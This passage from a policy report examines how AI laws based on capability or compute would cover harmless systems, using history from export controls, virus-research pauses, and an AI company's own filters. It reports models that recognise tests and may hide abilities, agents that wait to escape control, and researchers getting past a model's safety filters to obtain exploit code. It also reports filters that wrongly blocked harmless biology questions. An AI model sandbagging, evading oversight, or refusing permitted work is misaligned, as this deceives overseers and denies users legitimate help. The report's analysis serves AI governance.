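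All three counts may overstate the reach of the final law, which exempts some systems in sensitive areas if they do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task. The two 2023 studies used earlier drafts of the law, and the Institute left the exemption out because there was no official guidance on it. Five years after proposing the law, the Commission was still clarifying which systems count as high-risk. It published draft guidelines with examples in May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

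#### What the counts say about cost and error

The burden on each company can also be estimated in advance, though the estimates for the AI Act were far apart. The European Commission put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system. Its supporting study, which the appliedAI Institute cites, gave €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for a company with 50 employees and one product. Much of the difference depends on whether the company already has a quality management system, as an established maker of medical devices does, or has to build one, as a new start-up usually does.

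None of these projects had a separate group judge how dangerous each system was, so none measured overinclusion. The share of systems a rule covers doesn't show whether it is overinclusive. A rule covering only 5% of systems would be badly overinclusive if all the systems it covered were harmless. The large share of low-risk systems therefore doesn't support Hauer and colleagues' view that nobody need fear over-regulation. They also noticed possible underinclusion, and wondered whether systems for weather forecasting and smart homes were as harmless as the draft implied.

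### What carries over to a capability rule

The method also works well for capability-based rules. Several people can apply "greatly accelerate AI research" to systems as easily as "safety component", and officials can measure how often they agree. It would still make sense to include both lawyers and engineers and to report the unclear cases. A legislature could start with the 641 systems in the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which people have already classified under the AI Act, though the institute warns that most are industrial and that some lack details.

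The percentages don't apply to capability rules. A company normally tells customers what its product is for, so a reader can often apply a rule on use from the website alone, but few companies publish everything their product could do. Hauer and colleagues also had to remove entries that described a technology with no particular application, and those may be the general-purpose systems that a capability rule is meant to cover.

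Errors are also more likely to come in large groups. Many products run on the same few general-purpose models, and a capability rule may make a product illegal because of what its underlying model can do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 products run on one such model. If the readers can't agree on whether that model greatly accelerates AI research, the rule's coverage is uncertain by ten percentage points. Under a rule on use, the readers could consider those 100 products one at a time, and a mistake about one of them would change the coverage by only a tenth of a point.

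### How many models will pass a compute threshold?

A compute threshold should be the easiest kind of trigger to forecast, because it requires predicting only one number for each model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made such a forecast for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. It counted only notable models, those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important.

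Epoch AI estimated the largest training run in each future year by multiplying expected hardware spending by the computing power a dollar buys and by the length of the run. It assumed that smaller models' training compute, relative to the largest model's, would be distributed roughly as it had been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many models would have more than a tenth of the largest one's compute. It then drew random samples from that distribution and counted how many passed the threshold.

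| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the number of models over the threshold grows almost eightfold in three years, even though the law doesn't change. A legislature that expected to regulate a few giant models would be regulating hundreds. It might not mind if the only duty was a short report, but an agency that had to license each model would need many more staff.

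A threshold that moved with the technology would keep the number of covered models down. If a law covered only models trained with more than a tenth of the compute used for the largest one, it would cover 11 new notable models in 2030 under the median scenario. The number would be no easier to predict, however, because the conservative and aggressive figures are 3 and 56, which are proportionally further apart than 61 and 528.

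It is too early to say how accurate the forecast was. It implied about 10 models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2026. Epoch AI also keeps a list of models above 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In mid-2025 the list had 33 models, and only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. The list doesn't extend into 2026, so it can't show whether the number of models above 10<sup>26</sup> was on track to reach 30. In April 2026, MLex reported that tens more models were about to pass the EU's threshold, which suggests rapid growth, but the report doesn't give a count of models above either threshold.

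Even counting past models above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is hard, because many developers no longer publish how much compute they used for training. Epoch AI listed 33 such models and found 22 more that were probably below the threshold but that it couldn't rule out, so the true total might have been as high as 55. When a developer gives too little information, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's test scores. For models whose compute was already known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold.

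A regulator can require developers to report their compute, so it should be able to count the models above a threshold more accurately than an outsider. It would also need to decide what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-R1 and its base model as one model, while a law might treat them as two. Forecasts of notable models are of limited use for low thresholds. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the EU's lower threshold, but considered only 156 of them notable.

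### Why capability is harder to forecast

Arnold and Bernardo consider capability harder to measure and define than compute, and it is also harder to forecast. Predicting how many systems a capability rule will cover requires predicting both what future systems will be able to do and what the official tests will show.

Nobody has a complete inventory of what even one general-purpose model can do, and testers can check only the abilities they have thought of. A model that breaks into a test network can clearly hack, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have had poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A count of covered systems based on tests will therefore tend to miss some. It may also include some that do well on a tidy benchmark but badly at the real task, as Hong found with office work.

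A model can also gain abilities after its release without further training. In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google raised an existing OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the words "Let's think step by step." A rule with a threshold of 50% on those problems would have covered the model only after someone tried the phrase. Better tools and more computing time when the model is used can have similar effects, so the result of a scope test depends on the methods people have for using the model at the time.

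Some models also recognise tests, as GPT-6 Astra did in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulation. In a scope test, a model might hide an ability if showing it would lead to restrictions. The rule would then seem narrower than it is, and the hidden abilities might be the dangerous ones. Even if the model hides nothing, a developer could cause the same error by not trying very hard to get a high score.

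These problems make coverage uncertain, but researchers can reduce them with better tests, more varied instructions and repeated measurement. They can at least publish a range, as appliedAI in effect did with 18% to 58%.

### Why nobody can yet measure the share wrongly covered

Even if a legislature could predict exactly which systems a rule would cover, it still wouldn't know what share of them are harmless, which is the number it most needs, because there is no agreed record of which systems are dangerous. Investigators can study aircraft crashes to learn which designs were unsafe. But the worst harm that supporters of a ban expect from AI agents hasn't happened, and the incidents of 2026 involved too few models to show how common dangerous agents are.

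Waiting for a good safety record would take a long time. If 200 agents of one kind work for a year and none turns out to be dangerous, then by a standard statistical rule, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 200 such agents, or 1.5%, are dangerous. In the earlier example, a ban that cost $50 million per harmless system was worthwhile if more than about 0.5% were dangerous, so it would take a clean record for about 600 agents to show that the ban was a mistake. For the $0.5 million report, which was worthwhile if more than about 0.005% were dangerous, it would take about 60,000.

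Even those numbers assume that the agents are independent and that a dangerous one would reveal itself within the year. Agents running on the same model may share a flaw, in which case 600 of them provide much less evidence than 600 independent agents would. Cohen would also object that a patient agent shows no dangerous behavior until it has a good chance of succeeding.

Expert judgment is the obvious substitute, and a scope test can measure how often experts agree about danger as well as how often readers agree about wording. If supporters and critics of a ban gave very different answers about danger, the legislature would learn that redrafting alone couldn't resolve their dispute. It could also count the covered systems that both sides considered harmless. Few supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill are likely to think that Pluribus, the poker program that bluffs, endangers humanity. If a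 draft covered 95 systems and both sides agreed that 40 of them were harmless, they would have to accept that at least 42% of its coverage was a mistake.

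## What did earlier capability-based limits catch in practice?

Since the 1990s, governments have limited exports of fast computers, exports of tools for breaking into computers, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. AI companies now restrict some of their own models' abilities too. Each of these limits has affected harmless work, and they are well known partly for that reason. They therefore provide little evidence of how often capability limits go wrong, but they show how such errors happen and how long people take to correct them.

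### Tools for breaking into computers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement between countries to control exports of weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its 41 members added tools for "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), they wanted to stop companies selling spyware, including "state trojans", to repressive governments. One such product was FinFisher, made in Germany. In joint comments with other groups, the digital rights organisation EFF (2015) cited a wide range of evidence that such exports had led to human rights abuses.

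The definition, quoted in Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, covered software built or adapted specifically to hide from monitoring programs or to get past a device's defences. The software also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The controls applied to products for creating, delivering or operating such software, and to the technology for developing it.

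Schuett recommended joining conditions with "and" to narrow a rule, and this definition did so. But a good defensive tool can meet both conditions, because the definition described a technique that defenders use as well as attackers. For example, when a company hires specialists to test whether an intruder could get past its network's alarms, the specialists' software has to try to get past those alarms.

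In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, published a draft rule to put the agreement into American law. EFF objected that the draft left out the agreement's exceptions and explicitly added products for testing network security. The bureau also planned to refuse most licences for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker.

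Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) lists common defensive products that the industry feared would be covered, including security-testing tools, forensic toolkits and self-updating antivirus programs. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, the security companies Symantec and FireEye said the definition covered products that protect a computer by modifying its code. The control on development technology would also have covered code that proves a flaw is real, the kind of code Atlantis had to supply in DARPA's contest ten years later. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to show a French company a flaw in its own product.

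These problems came to light because the bureau asked for comments before the rule took effect. Companies had a commercial reason to call the draft too broad, but others agreed with them. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote that the definition included products "solely intended for research", as Defense Daily reported. Privacy International supported controls on spyware but thought the draft lacked strong protections for research. The bureau published answers to 32 common questions, which brought more objections. By late July, about ten weeks after publishing the draft, officials said they would write a new one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2015).

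Fixing the international wording took much longer. In 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry that the United States would not implement the controls and would try to change them. Every member had to agree to a change, and the first attempt failed that December. In 2017, four years after the original decision, the members exempted people who report software flaws or respond to cyberattacks, CyberScoop reported. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped negotiate the exemptions, wrote in The Hill that the aim was to avoid consequences that would "disrupt internet defenses". The European Union had adopted the 2013 wording in October 2014, so European companies worked under it for more than three years.

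Some lawyers saw the problem early. On the day the American draft appeared, the Export Law Blog (2015) said it had already guessed that the Bureau of Industry and Security was late because it was struggling with an overbroad definition. Just Security, a law website, warned that countries would find it hard to regulate FinFisher without also regulating "vulnerability information, or auto-updaters". The United States eventually adopted a version of the controls with the exemptions, as explained in the bureau's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022).

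Some evidence suggests that the controls helped. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher's maker with selling spyware to Turkey without an export licence. The controls gave prosecutors a law to enforce, but the charges came only after the sale, and other companies continued to sell spyware to governments.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

In 2011, two research groups changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. This was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities. Such experiments can help scientists recognise a dangerous strain before it evolves in nature, but an accident could start a pandemic. Akst reports in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that the H5N1 experiments led to a year-long moratorium on work with that virus. In October 2014, after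 safety lapses with anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for a wider group of experiments.

The US government stopped new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. HHS, the US health department, said this included any influenza virus, however mild. Work under government contracts had to stop, while researchers with grants could choose whether to pause.

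Some vaccine research fell under this wording. The MERS virus doesn't infect ordinary mice well, so researchers who want to test treatments in mice may first adapt the virus to them. This makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, even though the research is meant to protect people.

The pause cut off funding for 21 studies, according to Discover. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later made exceptions that let ten of them, almost half, go ahead. Those ten were not necessarily harmless, since officials may have thought some were risky but worth doing. In December 2017, after three years and two months, NIH lifted the pause and replaced it with case-by-case review. Some influenza and MERS studies were still on hold at that point.

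The 2014 pause took effect immediately, so nobody could comment on its wording first. President Trump's May 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also led to quick suspensions. It applies to infectious agents in general, and its list of forbidden outcomes includes making an agent resistant to useful treatments. In June, NIH (2025) announced it would end support for some foreign projects and suspend others.

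By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for research on tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C. NIH had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Twelve of the 22 tuberculosis awards were on the list because of the wording about resistance to treatment. On paper, a study of how resistance arises can look much like an attempt to create it. Most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists antibiotics or evades the immune system, and in some, researchers were trying to weaken it.

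Before the suspensions, expert staff at NIH's infectious disease institute had taken projects off the list because they considered them safe. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that these included nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies. NIH's deputy director overruled the staff. NIH said in a post, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that it had asked for every project that could potentially meet the definition and that the staff "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did.

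Pausing everything that might be dangerous can be sensible if the checking is quick, but in this case it was slow. ASM (2025), a society of microbiologists, wrote to NIH with the support of 40 organisations that the suspensions would make the country more vulnerable to infectious disease. A year later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that the flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had issued detailed guidance. According to that notice, the policy gives federal agencies 120 days to issue guidance, but the policy's own text gives them 180, which would end in January 2027.

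That policy, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), makes the categories clearer. It forbids federal funding for research that seeks a listed outcome, achieves one or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the results could seriously harm society. Research that only "could potentially" have such an outcome can get funding after an independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days. A study of how tuberculosis resists antibiotics would probably need this review, so the policy might delay it by a few months rather than block it.

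The policy also exempts purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless the work involves certain foreign countries or institutions. The restrictions apply once a researcher plans to make the agent. The policy therefore wouldn't restrict a protein-design model, though the model might be illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill. The policy offers weaker protection against someone who uses the model's design to make an agent without federal money.

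Supporters and critics still disagree about whether the restrictions prevent more harm than they cause. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director defended the ban by saying that the research can endanger American lives. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worried that restricting carefully regulated work would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

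Experience is unlikely to settle the matter. If the 21 studies paused in 2014 had continued for three years without an accident, that would have been 63 study-years of work. By the same statistical rule as before, the chance of an accident could still have been nearly 5% per study per year, which is far too high if an accident could start a pandemic. Nobody knows whether either pause prevented an outbreak, or how many people will fall ill because a tuberculosis study started late.

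### Fast computers

For much of the 1990s, the US government worried that other countries would use American computers to design nuclear weapons or do other military work. It divided countries into four tiers and set speed limits for exports to them, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Most of the controversy was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, Israel, Vietnam and most of the Middle East. Companies needed a licence to send those countries a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS for military use or 7,000 for civilian use, according to The New York Times (1999). They also had to notify the government before some civilian sales that didn't need a licence.

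A company could easily tell whether a computer was over the limit. But a fixed limit covered more and more ordinary products, because computers were getting faster so quickly. The government defined a supercomputer as one that ran at 195 MTOPS or more until September 1993, when it raised the threshold to 2,000. Six years later, a desktop computer was fast enough to meet the new definition.

That computer was Apple's Power Mac G4, which went on sale at the end of August 1999. According to Tom's Hardware, even the slowest version was too fast for unrestricted export. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* describes an advertisement in which Apple claimed that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time, and joked that PCs with Intel's Pentium chips were "harmless". The restriction was milder than Apple implied. The company could sell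 the computer freely in the United States and most rich countries, and would probably have had to notify the government before selling it to a civilian buyer in the third tier.

Computer companies had already lobbied for higher limits, warning that they could lose billions of dollars in sales to China. President Clinton announced an increase on 1 July, two months before the G4 went on sale, and the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) published the new rule in August. The rule immediately raised one limit for the third tier from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. But by law, the government had to wait about 180 days after a report to Congress before it could relax the requirement that companies notify it of sales. Apple therefore couldn't export the G4 freely until January 2000, even though the government had decided to allow it before the launch.

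That increase was soon too small. As Intel and AMD also released faster chips, the government raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and 195,000 in 2002, according to TechJunkie. The last limit was 30 times the one that had freed the G4 two years earlier. The White House had expected to change the limits often, and in 1999 it promised to review them every six months, according to the Arms Control Association.

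METR found that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would roughly triple during a 180-day wait. A threshold that covered only the most advanced models when Congress received the report could therefore cover many ordinary ones when it took effect.

The speed limits may have made it harder for foreign militaries to get the fastest machines, but they did little to protect against weapons that needed less computing. The United States had designed much of its own nuclear arsenal on computers slower than a Power Mac. The New York Times also pointed out that nobody could be sure a fast computer sold to a civilian in China would stay out of the military's hands.

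### AI companies' own limits

Several AI companies have set capability thresholds for themselves. When a model might be able to seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company turns on stronger filters or limits who may use the model. Anthropic first did this in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold.

Anthropic's filters became much broader when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It could also help researchers develop medicines, and the two kinds of work can look alike. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, for example, scientists isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

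Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what people ask Fable 5 and what it produces. If a classifier detects a restricted biology task, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. At launch, they blocked almost every question about biology, so a person who asked what a blood test meant could get an answer from the less capable model.

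Anthropic expected these errors and accepted them because it judged that the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. It then asked internal and external experts how to revise the rules, and trained a new classifier. On 7 August, about two months after the launch, it reported that the update had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

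There was a similar change for computer security. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its programming tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the security filters than with Fable 5. But Anthropic had also changed the rules to let people use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Part of the reduction therefore comes from allowing work that the company had previously blocked on purpose, rather than from classifiers getting better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

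The percentages also don't show how often the filters are wrong. An 85% reduction could mean that a filter now stops 3 of every 100 harmless biology questions instead of 20, or 3 of every 1,000 instead of 20. Anthropic gave a more useful figure in January 2025, when it reported that an experimental filter for questions about weapons raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or about 4 more refusals per 1,000 requests.

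Another restriction applied to AI development. Willison (2026), a programmer, quoted and criticised the launch announcement for Fable 5, which described safeguards that would make the model less effective for some of this work without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but how much of that traffic was harmless is unknown. A hidden limit is also much harder to correct, because a safety researcher who got poor results might blame the model rather than the safeguard and never complain.

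#### When the US government stepped in

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's filters and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American security teams.

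Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the controls kept a very capable model from its users without making that particular ability harder to get. The opinion article *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain for this reason. The government was also concerned about the company's conduct. Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities.

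The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and users got the model back with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming than before.

#### Access for verified researchers

Anthropic also lets some people use its models with fewer restrictions after checking who they are, an arrangement known as trusted access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work. The versions available to everyone still block most security work. A second programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives biologists and drug developers access to Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. It had just enrolled its first participants when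 Anthropic announced that model.

Access to Mythos 5.1 can make a large difference to a laboratory. Two outside organisations tested proteins that the model had designed to bind to 12 chosen targets, and nearly half of the proteins bound. The usual success rate is 10% to 15%, so a laboratory without the model might have to test three to five times as many designs for each one that works. If the university laboratory running the drug study used Fable 5.1, its requests for new molecules would go to a weaker model. It could apply for access to Mythos 5.1, but at launch only a set of American organisations could use it, so a laboratory in Kenya would have had to wait even if its research was harmless.

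The filters may have prevented serious harm. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). This is more direct evidence of a benefit than we have for the research pauses or the limits on computer speed. However, it comes from the company that runs the filters, and the scientists might have failed to make a weapon even with the models' help.

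### Where the likeness to a ban on AI agents fails

In most of these cases, someone warned about the error before or soon after the limit took effect, but correcting it took anywhere from weeks to years.

| Limit | Who foresaw the error | Time to a correction | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on tools for intrusion software | Lawyers, security companies and researchers, before the US rule took effect | 4 years for the international wording | All member countries |
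| 2014 research pause | Nobody had a chance to comment first | Just over 3 years, with earlier exceptions | US government |
| 2025 research suspensions | Staff at NIH | More than a year | White House and funding agencies |
| Limits on computer speed | Computer companies | About 6 months from announcement to full effect | President, after notice to Congress |
| Fable 5's biology filter | Anthropic | 2 months for everyday questions | Anthropic |

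The correction was quickest where one company could make it and slowest where dozens of governments had to agree. Cohen's proposal to support a ban with treaties could face the same delay. If a treaty's definition of long-term planning agents also covered drug research, one reluctant government might be able to block a change for years. But a treaty that is hard to loosen is also harder for companies to weaken through lobbying, which supporters of a ban would welcome.

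A ban on building agents might also be harder to correct because fewer people would know what it had stopped. Symantec could show officials an antivirus program, and Apple could put its computer in an advertisement. The tuberculosis researchers already had grants, so advocates could count the studies that had stopped. But if the law had stopped anyone from building the drug-study agent, the laboratory couldn't have shown that the agent worked. An early ban would probably draw fewer complaints than these limits did, even if it caused more damage.

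Trusted access works when the danger comes from the person using the system, because a company can check that a security researcher is honest. Cohen worries instead that an agent might act against its own users, and checking the pharmacologist in charge of the drug study would not make the agent safer. Vetting could still help if it ensured that only laboratories with good safeguards ran such agents, but someone would have to know which safeguards were good enough.

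Cohen could also object that the governments in these cases could risk correcting their rules by trial and error. When the United States raised the speed limit for computers, the worst likely result was that a foreign military would get somewhat better machines, and the government could lower the limit again. If a legislature relaxed a ban too early and an agent escaped human control, it might not be able to restore the ban in time.

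Gain-of-function research is the closest match, because a careful scientist with good intentions can still have an accident that could kill millions of people. But reviewers can make a reasonable guess about what the altered virus might do, because they know from the experiment's plan which virus the scientist will start with and what changes the scientist intends to make. A developer who trains an agent on outcomes knows what the agent will be rewarded for, but not how it will try to get those rewards.

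## How can a rule be written to spare helpful systems?

A flat ban on agents that can pursue a goal for more than 30 days would stop the university laboratory's drug study, even if the laboratory shortened it to six months. Lawmakers could let the study go ahead by exempting some kinds of system, testing systems before restricting them, or letting developers show that a system is harmless. They could also revise the rule as evidence comes in. Schwab and colleagues sorted prohibitions on AI into absolute bans, conditional bans, moratoriums and restrictions. Most of these methods turn an absolute ban into one of the other three, and each method could allow a dangerous agent.

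### Exemptions for narrow tools

The simplest exemption names a purpose, for example "This Act does not apply to systems used for medical research." But it ignores what else a system can do. The drug-study agent probably runs on a general-purpose model that can also write code and break into computers, and the exemption would let it work for months because its current job is medical. The exemption could also cover the software that proposed the nerve agent VX, which was a tool for medical research.

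An exemption can instead describe the system, for example as one that "can perform only a narrow set of tasks". Driverless cars and weather models would qualify, but the drug-study agent would not unless someone rebuilt it on a model with little knowledge outside biology and chemistry.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes a test based on how autonomous an AI system is, how general it is (how many kinds of task it can do) and how capable it is at those tasks. Systems that are strong in only one of these respects worry him least. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players. Systems that are strong in two are more useful but riskier, and he thinks managing them would take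 major efforts. He would prohibit systems that are strong in all three.

Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and doesn't claim that they are safe. He compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger.

A law based on this test might read, "No person may develop a system that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable." It is much narrower than the Sanders–Casar list of traits because a system must meet all three conditions to be covered. Suppose each feature alone covers 30% of harmless systems and 90% of dangerous ones, and the features are independent.

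| Wording | Harmless systems covered | Dangerous systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Any one feature is enough | 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> ≈ 66% | 1 − 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 99.9% |
| All three features are necessary | 0.3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 3% | 0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 73% |

The numbers are invented, and real features overlap, but requiring autonomy, generality and capability together would still spare many more harmless systems, though it would miss some dangerous ones. For example, it would miss a program that only breaks into networks, which may be autonomous and very capable but isn't general. A developer could also avoid the rule by selling a general, capable model without autonomy, which a customer could then add.

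In addition to the test, Aguirre wants governments to track computing power, cap how much of it AI systems may use, and hold developers strictly liable for highly autonomous, general and capable systems. If a developer persuaded a regulator that its system fell just outside the ban, the cap could still limit that system.

### A halt with exceptions

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft agreement that would halt progress in general-purpose AI, with exceptions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces the agreement.

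The agreement would prohibit training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. DeepSeek-R1 was above the upper limit, so nobody could train another model like it, but people could keep using existing models.

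Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, or about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, they would need about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Few people would wait four years, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years the same 16 chips could match a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under two months, without any inspector knowing.

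The agreement would therefore also restrict research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they want the restrictions as narrow as possible, with explicit exceptions for safe, application-specific AI such as driverless cars. Evo 2, the DNA model, was also above the limit, so a successor of the same size would need such an exception.

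Nobody has settled how to define the forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how inspectors could check compliance with MIRI's draft, leaves the choice of which research to restrict out of scope. A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would forbid activities, as described in the treaty, that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). If the description is loose, it might cover a chemist who finds a faster way to train a model of protein binding, since the method could also work for language models.

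The draft spares helpful systems mainly by not restricting existing models, and that exemption may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that if developers had trained an AI able to automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. If the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic meets that condition, the drug study might need permission to use an existing model.

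### Compute first, tests second

Under a two-stage rule, regulators use training compute to select which models to look at, and the developer's duties depend on the test results. A clause might read: "The developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must submit it for testing. Part 3 applies only to models that the tests show to have a listed ability."

Heim and Koessler, who recommend this division, would also let regulators impose precautions based on compute alone, as long as regulators can remove them if they prove unnecessary. A developer might have to guard a new model closely from the first day, but could relax its security if tests showed that less was needed.

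American legislators have proposed parts of such a rule. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The text on Congress.wiki calls for tests at least as tough as the methods people are likely to use to get around a model's safeguards. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Hassan, describes an earlier bill that limited its review to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Naming the risks spares a model that is very good at accounting and otherwise harmless. It also means that testers wouldn't look for an agent that resists its operators, though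 they might flag it for its hacking skill.

The first stage saves a lot of work because testers could concentrate on a few dozen large models instead of the thousands of products that use them. But no model below the threshold reaches the second stage. DeepSeek-R1 would not have been tested, and neither would most models distilled from larger ones. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a trigger, which would catch popular small models. That helps with harms that grow with use, but an agent could escape control even if it had only one user.

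### Presumptions that a developer can rebut

A rebuttable presumption, like the one in the EU's AI Act, leaves the legal test unchanged but decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. The developer loses if its model is above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. If the model is below the threshold, the Commission has to show that it should be classed as a systemic risk. If the Commission does so, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months and must give new reasons, which would be of little use for a project that lasted only six months.

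Arnold and Bernardo recommend exemption processes more generally and list the choices that a legislature has to make. A lenient process would spare more helpful systems, and a strict one would let fewer dangerous ones through:

| Choice | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The law presumes that the system qualifies | The developer must show that it does |
| Who decides | The developer | A regulator, or an independent body that certifies the system |
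| Duration | Permanent | Temporary |
| Speed | Automatic | After a review |

A legislature must also choose between a fixed formula and a flexible list of factors. A formula is quicker and lets developers know whether the rule covers them, but they can also see exactly what they have to get around.

One of their examples is a model that has not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of use. This would work well for a risk like helping amateurs make weapons, because thousands of users would probably have tried to get that help. It works badly for the danger Cohen describes, since an agent waiting for an opportunity to cause harm could also have caused none after several months. A legislature could allow the exemption for some risks and refuse it for others.

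Arnold and Bernardo also list groups that lawmakers might exempt entirely, including small businesses, developers of open-source models and organisations that provide low-cost social services. These exemptions protect those who can't afford to comply, but a company's small size doesn't make its agent safer. Tiered requirements are a compromise. For example, a small developer might have to report on its system but not run expensive tests.

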